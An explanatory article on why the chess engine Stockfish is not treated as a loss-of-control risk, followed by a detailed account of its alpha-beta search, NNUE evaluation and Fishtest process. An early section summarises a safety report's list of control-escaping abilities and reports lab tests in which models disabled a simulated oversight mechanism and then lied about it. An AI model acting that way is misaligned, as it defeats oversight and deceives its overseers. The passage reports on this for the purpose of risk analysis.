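# Why chess engines such as Stockfish are not treated as a loss-of-control risk

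## What Stockfish is, and what loss of control means

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. It plays far better than any human. It has no board display, so people usually run it through a separate program that draws the board and relays the moves. Large chess websites offer it for analysing games. Researchers do not count it among the AI systems that might escape human control. The reason is not entirely obvious, because superhuman skill at planning towards a goal is a large part of what worries them about other AI systems.

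### Origin and strength

The engine descends from Glaurung, an earlier open-source engine by the Norwegian programmer Tord Romstad. According to Stockfish's *About* page, Marco Costalba turned Glaurung 2.1 into Stockfish 1.0 in November 2008. Romstad and a third programmer, Joona Kiiski, joined the project, and Stockfish gradually replaced Glaurung. Costalba is Italian, and the name jokingly refers to dried cod, which is produced in Norway and cooked in Italy. Volunteers now develop the engine. Its licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License, lets anyone copy, change or sell the program, provided they pass on the source code as well.

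The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18. Elo is the rating system that chess players use, and a gap between two ratings predicts the score when the two sides meet, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. For a player who leads by $D$ points, the usual formula for the expected score per game is

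$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 44 rating points gives an expected score of about 0.56 per game. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), lists the same figure for any rating gap from 40 to 46 points. So over a hundred games, the new version should score about 56 points and the old one 44.

That looks like a modest edge beside the team's other result, which is that Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. (In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours.) Draws explain most of the mismatch. Top engines draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position, so one engine can win far more games than it loses and still have only a small rating lead. In an example from the Stockfish project's FAQ, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. The score is 58.5 to 41.5, a gap of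 roughly 60 Elo points.

The same FAQ calls it "almost impossible" to rate Stockfish on the human scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of wins and draws. FIDE's table also cannot distinguish between rating gaps above 735 points, because it gives the stronger player an expected score of 1.0 for all of them. Some engine rating lists had Stockfish 15.1 above 4000, but those ratings depend on which other engines are in the pool and cannot be compared across lists.

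In August 2014, Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, lost a match to Stockfish 5 even with handicaps in his favor. He played two games with help from another chess engine and two with the white pieces and an extra pawn, and lost each half by 1.5 to 0.5. When the developers released Stockfish 18, they described it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. On the best hardware, it could search more than 500 million positions a second.

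### What loss of control means

AI researchers and governments use "loss of control" to mean something more specific than a machine misbehaving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, applies the term to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A general-purpose system can perform a wide range of tasks. The second half of the definition excludes cases where people can readily regain control. An industrial robot that ignores its stop button is outside its operator's control for the moment, but somebody can still cut the power.

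For a system to get into that position and stay there, it would need abilities that people could not easily counter. Experts disagree about the exact combination and about how strong each ability would have to be. Bengio and colleagues list these candidates:

- acting autonomously, which includes making plans, using tools and reaching long-term goals in spite of obstacles;
- deception, meaning behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others;
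- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want and how they reason;
- situational awareness, or the use of information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test;
- getting round or disabling the mechanisms that monitor it;
- persuasion;
- making and maintaining copies or variants of itself.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems at the time did not have these abilities at the level the scenarios require. Early forms had already appeared in laboratory tests. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree sharply about where this leads. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never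 acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues set out two conditions besides ability. The system must have a propensity to use its abilities in ways that undermine control, either because someone directed it to or because training gave it goals its developers did not intend. People must also have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Bengio and colleagues assess opportunity by considering how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. For instance, a program with access to cloud computing could start up new machines, which a customer service chatbot could not.

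Misuse and ordinary malfunctions of a chess engine are not loss of control, because people can still step in. A tournament player who secretly consults Stockfish on a phone is misusing it. The engine does what its user asks, and the harm comes from the user's intention to cheat. If a faulty chess program sends the engine an impossible position and the engine crashes, that is a malfunction, and restarting the program fixes it.

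These categories are not always distinct. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use separately but class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable behaviour such as fabricated information and flawed code. They also allow that someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, so misuse could lead to loss of control. Whatever the cause, the distinguishing feature of loss of control is that people have no clear way to stop or correct the system.

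Read strictly, the definition excludes Stockfish because it covers only general-purpose AI. The report's glossary gives playing chess as an example of narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or a few very similar ones. This classification doesn't explain why the engine is harmless. Without the words "general-purpose", the definition covers any situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Whether a chess engine could ever be in that situation depends on how it works and what it is attached to.

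### Why a chess engine enters the debate

Stockfish comes up in arguments about AI risk partly because of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. They use the engine to show that a machine can act as if it wants something without having any feelings about it. A review in Lawfare quotes their point that an engine can reasonably be described as "wanting" to win if it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. They think training a system to succeed at any task tends to produce this kind of behaviour.

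Stockfish also illustrates the claim that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains the book's distinction between hard calls, which depend on countless small details, and easy calls, which concern only the final outcome. Nobody can follow each molecule in a melting ice cube, but the cube will melt. Similarly, a person playing Stockfish cannot know which moves it will make but can be quite sure of losing. The book treats the danger from superintelligence as an easy call.

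Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, questions the first step. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. He has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed.

Whether or not Stockfish "wants" to win, it is an awkward example for the side that introduced it. It is superhuman at chess and pursues a result relentlessly, even in a won game, yet it is harmless. Its code has been free to copy since 2008, so nobody could recall it if it turned out to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this problem among the difficulties of powerful AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that make them work) anyone can download, but nobody worries about it with Stockfish. Superhuman skill and single-minded pursuit of an outcome are therefore not enough to make a system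 a threat, and anyone who thinks they are dangerous in other systems has to say what those systems add. Anyone who finds Stockfish reassuring about other systems needs an argument too, because the reassurance extends only to systems that share whatever makes the engine safe.

### A common explanation, and three questions about it

One popular explanation for why Stockfish is not treated as a loss-of-control risk is the way it chooses moves, which combines search and evaluation. In search, Stockfish works through possible moves and replies to see where they lead, using a heavily refined form of a method called alpha-beta search. In evaluation, a small, fast neural network called NNUE gives a position a number that estimates how good it is for one side, without looking further ahead.

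People usually contrast Stockfish with a language-model agent, which is a language model that plans in text and acts through tools such as a command line or a browser. A plan inside Stockfish is always a sequence of chess moves with a score, whereas an agent can write a plan to do almost anything, including misleading the person who gave it the task. This contrast is the basis for the explanation that search and evaluation make a system predictable and safe, while free-form planning in language does not.

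The contrast is real, but the explanation conflates several things. Comparing Stockfish with a car's satnav helps to distinguish them, because a satnav also searches through possibilities and ranks them by a number.

At each junction, a navigation app can recommend any of the roads that lead away. Those roads are its **action set**, all the options a system can choose between. Its map, with estimated travel times, is its **world model**, what a system represents about its surroundings and uses to predict the results of its choices. The app ranks routes by arrival time, so arrival time is its **objective**, the quantity a system uses to rank outcomes when it chooses.

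Each of these can change while the method of finding a route stays the same. An engineer could connect the satnav to the steering, so that its choices moved the car without a driver. Somebody could add live data on where other cars are heading, so that it took account of how their drivers react. Or the maker could replace arrival time with the number of advertisements the driver passes, and the same search would produce very different routes. For Stockfish, the action set is the list of legal moves (20 in the starting position), the world model covers the pieces and the rules of chess, and the objective concerns the result of the game.

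With those terms in hand, the popular explanation splits into three separate questions.

1. **Can people predict what the system will do?** Adler's example already shows that this has more than one meaning, since a person may be able to predict the result of a game against Stockfish without being able to predict a single move of it.
2. **Are its effects bounded?** In other words, is there a limit to what the system can change in the world, however well or badly it chooses?
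3. **Is it safe to deploy?** This depends on the setting as well as on the system: who uses it, what they connect it to and what happens when it is wrong.

A "yes" to one of these questions does not guarantee a "yes" to the others. An honest casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but the wheel can only produce a number. A demolition charge is highly predictable, but it brings down a building. Whether it is safe to set off depends on whether everyone has left, which nobody can learn by studying the explosive. For Stockfish, the answer to the third question depends on where it is. It is welcome on a phone at home, but the same phone in a player's pocket at a tournament is a serious problem for the organisers.

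## How Stockfish searches for a move

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a computer could pick a chess move, and Stockfish still follows his outline. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, compared such a program to a beginner who knows a few principles and has tremendous energy for calculation. The basic steps are:

1. List the legal moves in the position.
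2. Play one of them on an internal board.
3. List the opponent's legal replies, play one of those, and carry on in the same way until the line is long enough.
4. Give the final position a score.
5. Take moves back, try the alternatives, and pass the scores back towards the starting position.

### The list of moves

In Shannon's definition, a position is a short record of where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), what the last move was (which affects en passant captures), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. The last item matters because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

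A program can work out every legal move from this record. Shannon's design first lists the squares each piece could go to, then tries each move and throws out any that would leave the player's own king in check. Stockfish's search code from 2025 similarly runs through "pseudo-legal" moves, which follow the rules for how the pieces move but may leave the king in check, and skips any that fail a legality test.

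Shannon pointed out that a machine with only this part could play legal chess by choosing moves at random. He played a few games against that strategy and usually checkmated it within four or five moves. A modern engine chooses from the same list of legal moves, but it chooses much better.

To compare moves, Stockfish makes a move on its internal board, searches the resulting position, and then undoes the move. The position in the actual game does not change during the search.

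### Minimax

A move should be judged by the score after the opponent's best reply, rather than by the highest score it could lead to, because the opponent also gets to choose. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best reply holds White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White should therefore play the first move, even if another would turn out better after a blunder by Black.

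This rule is called minimax. White picks the move with the maximum value, on the assumption that Black will pick the reply with the minimum value, and so on down the line. Programmers count the length of a line in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. For a search of $n$ plies, the value of a position $P$ is

$$V_n(P) = \begin{cases} f(P) & \text{if } n = 0 \\ \max_m V_{n-1}(mP) & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_m V_{n-1}(mP) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

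Here $mP$ is the position after move $m$, and $f(P)$ is the evaluation, which Stockfish computes with its NNUE network. If the game has ended, the value is the game's result.

Most programs use a shorter version. Whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so a program can score every position from the point of view of the side to move and flip the sign at each ply. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) gives the formula as the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote it, for a position $p$ with $d$ possible moves leading to positions $p_1$ to $p_d$:

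$$F(p) = \begin{cases} f(p) & \text{if } d = 0 \\ \max(-F(p_1), \ldots, -F(p_d)) & \text{if } d > 0 \end{cases}$$

Stockfish's search function contains the same minus sign. It calls itself on the position after each move and reverses the sign of the answer.

Minimax treats the opponent as a player who always picks the reply with the worst score for the engine. It leaves out almost everything a human player might know about an opponent, such as tiredness or a habit of falling into traps.

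Plain minimax is too slow to search more than a few moves ahead. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and three moves by each side give about $10^9$. Examining that many positions at one per microsecond, a speed he called very optimistic, would take more than 16 minutes. Stockfish on the best hardware, at 500 million positions a second, would need two seconds. But each extra pair of moves multiplies the work by 1,000, so four moves by each side would take over half an hour, and five would take about 23 days. Searching to the end of the game is infeasible because, by Shannon's estimate, there are around $10^{120}$ variations from the starting position.

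### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as minimax but can skip many positions. Say White has two moves, A and B. Black's two replies to A score +0.3 and +0.5. Black would choose the +0.3 reply, so A is worth +0.3 to White.

The search now turns to B, and the first reply it tries scores +0.1. B cannot be worth more than +0.1 to White, because Black can always choose that reply over a worse one, such as one that gives away the queen. White can already get +0.3 from A, so the search can skip all the other replies to B.

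Alpha-beta search is named after two numbers it tracks. Alpha is the score the side to move can already count on elsewhere. Beta is the limit set by the opponent's alternatives. If a position is worth beta or more to the side to move, the opponent has an equal or better option earlier in the line and no reason to allow it. The search can then stop examining that position at once, which programmers call a cutoff.

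How much this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the search had started with B, it would have looked at every reply to B and then both replies to A, skipping nothing. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that move order greatly affects how much work the search does, though it doesn't change the answer. In the worst case, alpha-beta examines as many final positions as minimax.

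Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, analysed the best case, in which the search always tries the best move first. If every position has $b$ moves and the search is $n$ plies deep, the number of final positions it has to examine is

$$b^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} + b^{\lceil n/2 \rceil} - 1$$

The brackets mean rounding $n/2$ down and up. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for people who write engines, credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961. With 35 moves per position and a depth of 6 plies, minimax would examine $35^6$ final positions, or about 1.84 billion. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta would examine 85,749 of them, or about one in 21,000. To search 12 plies, it would examine only about twice as many final positions as minimax does for 6.

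No program orders moves perfectly, since it would have to know the best moves before searching for them. Real programs get close, though. *Research Re* (2024), an older thesis that went online that year, notes that many authors had reported search trees within 50% of the optimal size.

### Reusing earlier work

Even perfect alpha-beta search would be too slow to reach the depths that engines reach now, so Stockfish adds many shortcuts. Some mainly save time, but others can change the search's result, and the developers accept occasional mistakes because the extra depth is worth more. *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, an anonymous set of notes for developers, describes many of these shortcuts as technically unsound but effective in practice.

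Iterative deepening is one of the simplest additions. Stockfish searches one ply deep, then starts again at two plies, then three, and so on until it is stopped. With plain minimax and 35 moves per position, all the shallower rounds together would add only about 3% to the work of the last one. Chessprogramming wiki's *Iterative Deepening* explains that programmers adopted the method to manage time and then found that it also helped with move ordering. The best move from one round is a good one to try first in the next. Each round also gives Stockfish an estimate of the score. It starts the next round with alpha and beta close to that estimate, which produces more cutoffs, and widens the gap if the true score falls outside it.

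With iterative deepening, the last finished round may be too shallow. A move that looks best at 20 plies may lose a rook at 21, and Stockfish will play it if time runs out before the search finds the loss.

The depth that Stockfish reports only counts the rounds of iterative deepening and has no simple connection to how far the search has looked, according to *General terms*, part of the engine's developer documentation. The deepest lines usually go well past that depth, while many others stop short of it.

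Stockfish also stores results in a **transposition table**, so that it doesn't have to search the same position repeatedly. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. For instance, White can move the king's pawn two squares and then bring out the king's knight, or bring out the knight first, and the position will be the same if Black plays the same reply. For each position, the table can hold a score, the depth of the search that produced it, the best move found and whether the score is exact or only a limit. When the position comes up again, Stockfish can use the stored score if the earlier search was deep enough. If it wasn't, Stockfish can still use the stored move to decide which move to search first.

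A score stored in the table may not account for the history of the game. In the example above, one order ends with a knight move and the other with a pawn move, so the two positions have different counts towards the 50-move rule even though the pieces stand on the same squares. This rarely matters in the opening, but late in an endgame it can turn a win into a draw. Stockfish has what its developers call a "partial workaround". The rule allows a draw after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move, and once the count reaches 90, the main search no longer cuts a line short because of a stored score. The table can also confuse two positions that share the same key, which can produce an illegal move, according to the anonymous developer notes. The engine therefore checks moves from the table before it uses them.

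Stockfish's move-ordering code starts with the move from the transposition table, then goes through captures that look good, promising quiet moves (roughly, moves that don't capture anything), bad captures and finally the remaining quiet moves. To rank the quiet moves, Stockfish keeps running statistics on which moves have worked well elsewhere in the search. A bad order would only slow the search in plain alpha-beta, but in Stockfish it can also make the result less accurate, because moves near the back of the list get a shallower search.

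### Stopping at a quiet position

Shannon saw that scoring a position halfway through an exchange makes no sense. If White captures Black's queen on the last ply of a line, White appears to be a queen ahead, although Black is about to take White's queen in return. He wanted programs to evaluate only "relatively quiescent positions", where nothing drastic is about to happen.

Stockfish deals with this by adding a quiescence search when the main search runs out of depth. This smaller search considers only captures, or ways out of check if the king is under attack. The side to move can also decline to capture and accept the evaluation of the position as it stands. Otherwise, a player whose only capture is terrible would seem forced to make it.

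The quiescence search can miss a quiet move with a deadly threat, since it skips most quiet moves. It also skips many captures to save time. In the 2025 code, it usually ignores everything after the first two moves on its list, unless a move gives check, promotes a pawn or captures on the square where the opponent has just moved. The search reduces the horizon effect, in which a disaster lies just beyond the end of the search, but doesn't eliminate it.

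### Skipping moves on a guess

Human players ignore nearly all possible continuations. Shannon describes an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud as they chose a move. One master looked at 44 positions in total before choosing. Shannon wanted machines to be selective too. He called this approach "type B" and the strategy of following every variation to the same depth "type A". Stockfish is also selective, but it still examines millions of positions.

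Stockfish can save work with **null-move pruning**, which tests what would happen if a player passed. Stockfish passes on its internal board, although passing is illegal in chess, and searches the opponent's replies to a much smaller depth. With 12 plies left, for example, the 2025 code reduced the search depth by at least 9. If the result still reaches beta, the score needed for a cutoff, Stockfish can stop searching the position. Passing is usually worse than making a good move, so a real move would almost certainly reach beta as well.

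The reasoning behind the null move, or pass, fails in zugzwang, where a player would be fine if they could pass but every legal move makes things worse. Zugzwang is most common in endgames with few pieces, so Stockfish doesn't try the null move when the side to move has only a king and pawns. At depths of 16 plies or more, it also verifies the result with a second search that doesn't use the null move. The computer scientists Tabibi and Netanyahu proposed a related safeguard, in which the program continues searching at reduced depth after a successful null move instead of immediately ending its search of the position.

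The developers are still adjusting the technique. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) records a change from July 2026 that makes the reduction larger when the position is overwhelmingly favourable. The new version won 22,383 and lost 22,000 of 85,504 fast test games, and won 53,879 and lost 53,224 of 205,800 slower ones. These tiny margins were enough for the change to pass, and nobody had to prove that the larger reduction would never overlook a good move.

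**Late-move reductions** rely on the ordering instead. If the best moves are usually near the front of the list, the search can spend less effort on the rest. Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* describes a typical scheme in which the first three or four moves get a full search and many later ones a shallower one. Stockfish's reductions can begin with the second move. If we ignore rounding and a long list of adjustments, the number of plies that the 2025 code took off was roughly

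$$r \approx 1.06 + 0.52 \ln d \, \ln m$$

for the $m$-th move in a position with $d$ plies left. With 20 plies left, that is about 2 plies for the second move and nearly 6 for the twentieth. If a move does better than expected in the shallow search, Stockfish usually searches it again at or near full depth.

According to the wiki, these reductions can often bring the effective branching factor below 2, so each extra ply less than doubles the work, whereas plain minimax would multiply it by 30 or more. The technique became very popular in 2005 after two open-source engines used it, including Glaurung, Stockfish's ancestor.

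Late-move reductions can miss a move that looks pointless or bad until much later. Suppose a player can give up a rook and force checkmate 15 plies later. The sacrifice may rank low on the list, and a shortened search will reach the loss of the rook but not the checkmate. Shannon anticipated this problem too, warning that a program should not screen out moves that merely look bad, because leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is often very strong.

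Near the end of a line, Stockfish stops trying further quiet moves. In the 2025 code, it generally did so once it reached the sixth move if three plies were left and the position wasn't improving. It never does this in the position on the actual board, where it searches every legal move at least a little. Stockfish may also search a move more deeply than usual if that move appears much better than all the alternatives.

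### When the search ends

A search can end when it reaches a limit the user has set on time, depth or the number of positions. If the user has asked for a checkmate within a certain number of moves, the engine stops when it finds one. In a timed game, Stockfish works out how long to search. It stops earlier if the same move has remained the best for many rounds, and takes longer if its score is falling or the best move keeps changing. If there is only one legal move, it normally takes no more than half a second, which is a courtesy to people watching, according to a comment in the code.

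The program running the engine can also send a stop command. The search checks for a stop signal at each new position, so it can stop partway through a line of moves. Open-ended analysis has no time limit, so the engine keeps searching until the command arrives. If it reaches its maximum depth first, it waits for the command.

When a search is interrupted, Stockfish discards any unfinished calculations, because a score based on only some of the opponent's replies could be badly wrong. It then sends the best move from the results it had already completed, often with a predicted reply from the opponent.

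That move is the first in a line of play called the principal variation, which is the closest thing Stockfish has to a plan. On its next turn, the engine starts a new search from the new position and switches to a different line if the old one no longer scores best. It can reuse entries in the transposition table and statistics on successful moves to speed up the new search. It normally resets the statistics before a new game.

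### Why every plan stays on the board

Stockfish can choose only from the list of legal moves, and nothing in the search can add to that list. A user can restrict the engine to certain legal moves but cannot give it other options. It cannot even resign or offer a draw, as chess players ordinarily can. If the player to move has no legal moves, the engine reports checkmate or stalemate without searching.

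Deeper in the search, Stockfish also checks that each move is legal before following it. The engine sends an expected reply along with its chosen move. If the search hasn't produced that reply, Stockfish may look for one in the transposition table, but it uses the stored move only if it is legal in that position.

The null move, which passes the turn and changes nothing else, is a partial exception because passing isn't legal in chess. Stockfish uses it only as a test inside the search. The code doesn't allow it in the position where the search starts or along the principal variation, so the engine can't play it or include it in a plan.

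The way programs store moves is just as restrictive. In Shannon's design, a move consists of a starting square, a destination square and, if a pawn is promoting, the piece it becomes. Stockfish's moves contain much the same information. That format cannot represent "open a file" or "send a message", so the search could not include either action even if it would help win the game.

Shannon regarded this as one of the attractions of chess for a programmer. In a later paper (1953), he wrote that the rules of a game give a machine a "sharply limited environment" with a clearly defined goal. A computer a thousand times as powerful would let Stockfish look further ahead and make fewer mistakes, but its plans would still be sequences of chess moves.

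## How Stockfish scores a position

Until 2020, Stockfish scored the position at the end of each line with a handwritten formula. It now uses the NNUE network.

### The handwritten evaluation

Shannon's 1950 paper included a simple formula of this kind, which counts the pieces and a few other features on each side and adds up the differences:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

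Each $\Delta$ means White's count minus Black's. The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which tend to be weak. $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves. Suppose White has an extra knight but two fewer pawns, one more isolated pawn and four more legal moves. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.4 = +0.9, so White is ahead by slightly less than a pawn.

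Stockfish's handwritten evaluation was a much longer formula of the same type. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20160207-2100* (2016) mentions terms for pawn structure, passed pawns (those no enemy pawn can stop), space and king safety. Experts wrote the terms, and developers adjusted the numbers by playing test games. Anyone who disagreed with a score could look through the terms to find the cause. But the formula contained only what somebody had thought to include. For example, a programmer had to notice that an exposed king is in more danger while the opponent still has a queen, and write a rule for it.

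The replacement came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 2018, Yu Nasu described a small neural network that could score shogi positions very quickly on an ordinary processor. He called it NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network." Other programmers adapted it for chess, and Stockfish adopted it in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games in which the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points, even though it searched only about half as many positions per second.

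The handwritten formula stayed in the program for another three years. The developers deleted it in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. A gap of that size gives the stronger side an expected score of about 0.81 per game. Stockfish 16.1, from February 2024, was the first release without the formula.

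### How NNUE turns a position into a number

*The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, explains the network that Stockfish adopted in 2020. Later versions are larger and have extra inputs but work in much the same way.

1. The engine describes the position with a long list of inputs that are either on or off. Each one combines the square of a king with the type and square of another piece, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 41,024 inputs, including a few unused ones left over from shogi. The engine keeps two of these lists, one for each king.
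2. Each input has its own column of 256 weights. For each list, the engine adds up the columns of all the inputs that are on, plus a fixed column of starting values. This produces 256 numbers per list.
3. The engine joins the two sets of numbers, with the side to move first. It raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 127 to 127.
4. The resulting 512 numbers go through two small layers, each of which produces 32 numbers. Every number in a layer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before, scaled down and limited to the same range.
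5. A final weighted sum turns the last 32 numbers into one score for the side to move.

The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, and the other layers have about 17,500 in total. Using all the first layer's weights for every position would be far too slow, but the engine needs only the weights for inputs that are on. No more than 30 inputs in each list can be on at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

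The engine can save even more work because a move changes very few inputs. If $b$ is the column of starting values and $w_i$ is the column for input $i$, the first layer's sums for one list are

$$a = b + \sum_{i\ \text{on}} w_i$$

When a knight goes from g1 to f3, one input turns off and another turns on. The engine can update the old sums instead of starting again:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{knight on g1}} + w_{\text{knight on f3}}$$

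A capture changes one more column, the one for the captured piece. If a king moves, the engine must recalculate that king's sums, because every input in that king's list includes its square. For other moves, cp4space estimates that updating the sums is about ten times as efficient as adding up all the active columns, which is in turn about 1,000 times as efficient as an ordinary calculation with every column.

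The network uses only whole numbers because processors can handle many small ones at once, and because adding a column of weights and later subtracting it leaves no rounding error. According to Stockfish's FAQ, an evaluation takes less than a microsecond. The engine doesn't use a graphics chip, the usual hardware for large neural networks, because such chips are inefficient for a network this small and for alpha-beta search.

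The 2020 network's inputs didn't include whether a player could still castle or capture en passant, or most of the information needed to apply the draw rules. Other code adjusted the score for the 50-move rule, and the search accounted for the rest by following the rules of chess.

### The current network

Stockfish 19 uses a version of the network called SFNNv16. It builds on a change from November 2025, when the developers added "threat inputs" for pairs of pieces in which one attacks or protects the other, such as a knight on f3 and an enemy pawn on e5. Before this change, the network had to compute these relationships from the pieces' locations. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes more than half a year of work on the new inputs, with contributions from the developers of several other engines.

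The developers then looked for unnecessary threat inputs, and in February 2026 they removed those for threats against kings, which saved 13 megabytes (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). They also widened the second layer from 16 numbers to 32, because the first layer had become much smaller since they introduced threat inputs. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 19, new inputs for pairs of pawns made SFNNv16 stronger, and removing redundant threat inputs made the program smaller.

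The announcement doesn't give the network's size. Shortly before Stockfish added threat inputs, the network was roughly 150 megabytes, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251102-1504* (2025). If most of its weights were 16-bit numbers, as in 2020, it would have had about 75 million weights, seven times as many as the first network.

Stockfish 19 also dropped a second, smaller network, which the engine had used since version 16.1 to save time in positions where one side was far ahead in material. The small network was extra work to maintain and could be badly wrong about fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold a draw because the stronger side cannot break through. The engine misjudged a fortress in one test game, apparently because the material gap was so large that every position went to the small network. The developers removed the small network in May 2026, even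 though the version without it had failed two tests. In the longer test, that version won 99,181 games and lost 99,760 out of almost 387,000, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) shows.

### Where the weights come from

A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It gives the network a position, compares the network's score with a target score, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for a huge number of positions.

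Stockfish produced the training targets for its first networks by searching millions of positions to a moderate depth. The networks learned to predict the results without searching. With a new network, the engine could then search more accurately and provide better targets for the next one. Producing the targets takes far more computing than training the network, because each target requires a search with thousands of evaluations.

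Since Stockfish 14, released in 2021, the training data has also included positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Kappe writes in *Stockfish*, a thread on a computer chess forum, that each record in Leela's data contains a position, a score, the best move and the result of the game, among other things. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network to make the targets consistent.

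This process never gives the network a definition of king safety or a weak pawn. If the network has anything like these concepts, it learned them because they helped it predict the scores.

### What the score means

Chess programs traditionally gave scores in pawns, so +1.0 meant an advantage worth about one pawn. That scale made less sense once the evaluation was no longer a count of material. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, a score of +1.0 has meant that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Nearly all the other games would be draws. At 0.0, both sides have the same chance of winning, but a draw is almost certain.

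The developers fit this scale to the results of games that Stockfish plays against itself. In January 2026, they updated it with data from 3.1 million games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). The update raised the number of internal units in a score of +1.0 from 377 to 385, so a position that used to show +1.00 would then show about +0.98.

These chances don't apply to games between people, who make many more mistakes. They also depend on the time available, since faster games produce fewer draws. The model in Stockfish's FAQ is based on games in which each side had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move.

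Some scores are based on endgame tablebases rather than the network's evaluation. Users can give Stockfish these databases, which list the correct result for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. The set for seven pieces takes up about 17 terabytes. If the search finds a forced way into a winning tablebase position, Stockfish reports a score close to 200. For example, a score of 199.50 means that it can get there in 50 plies, or 25 moves by each side.

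### How Stockfish gets stronger

Stockfish improves when people propose changes and test them. Anyone can submit a code change or a new network they have trained to Fishtest, the project's testing system. Volunteers' computers then download the current and proposed versions, play them against each other and upload the results.

Most changes make such a small difference that it takes tens of thousands of games to detect. To avoid playing more than necessary, Fishtest uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence as the games come in. It compares two hypotheses, for example that a change makes no difference ($H_0$) and that it gains 2 points on a scale related to Elo ($H_1$). The evidence is the log-likelihood ratio

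$$\Lambda = \ln \frac{P(\text{results so far} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{results so far} \mid H_0)}$$

The change passes if $\Lambda$ reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. At 2.94, the results are about 19 times as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. With these limits, there is roughly a 5% chance of passing a change that makes no difference, and the same chance of failing one that gains 2 points.

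A change usually has to pass a test with fast games and then another with slower ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) gives the results for a network from April 2026 with new inputs for pawns that block each other. The network passed the fast test with a score of 50.4% after 47,520 games, and the slow one with 50.2% after 123,756. A change that simplifies the program faces an easier test, which only has to rule out a significant loss of strength.

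Most proposed changes to Stockfish fail testing. For version 15, the team tested nearly 13,000 and kept about 200, or one in 65. Volunteers' computers played around a billion games in a year for these tests.

With so many attempts, some changes will pass by luck. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* therefore recommends trying an idea no more than four or five times. It also warns that the measured gains of successful changes are too high on average, because lucky results are more likely to pass. A change may also work well only with the openings that Fishtest uses. The project checks its overall progress by playing new versions against an older release.

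Fishtest can also tune numbers in the code. It changes many of them slightly at random, plays games and moves the numbers in whichever direction seems to help. A developer can end up with a constant that works well without a specific reason for its value.

### No learning during play

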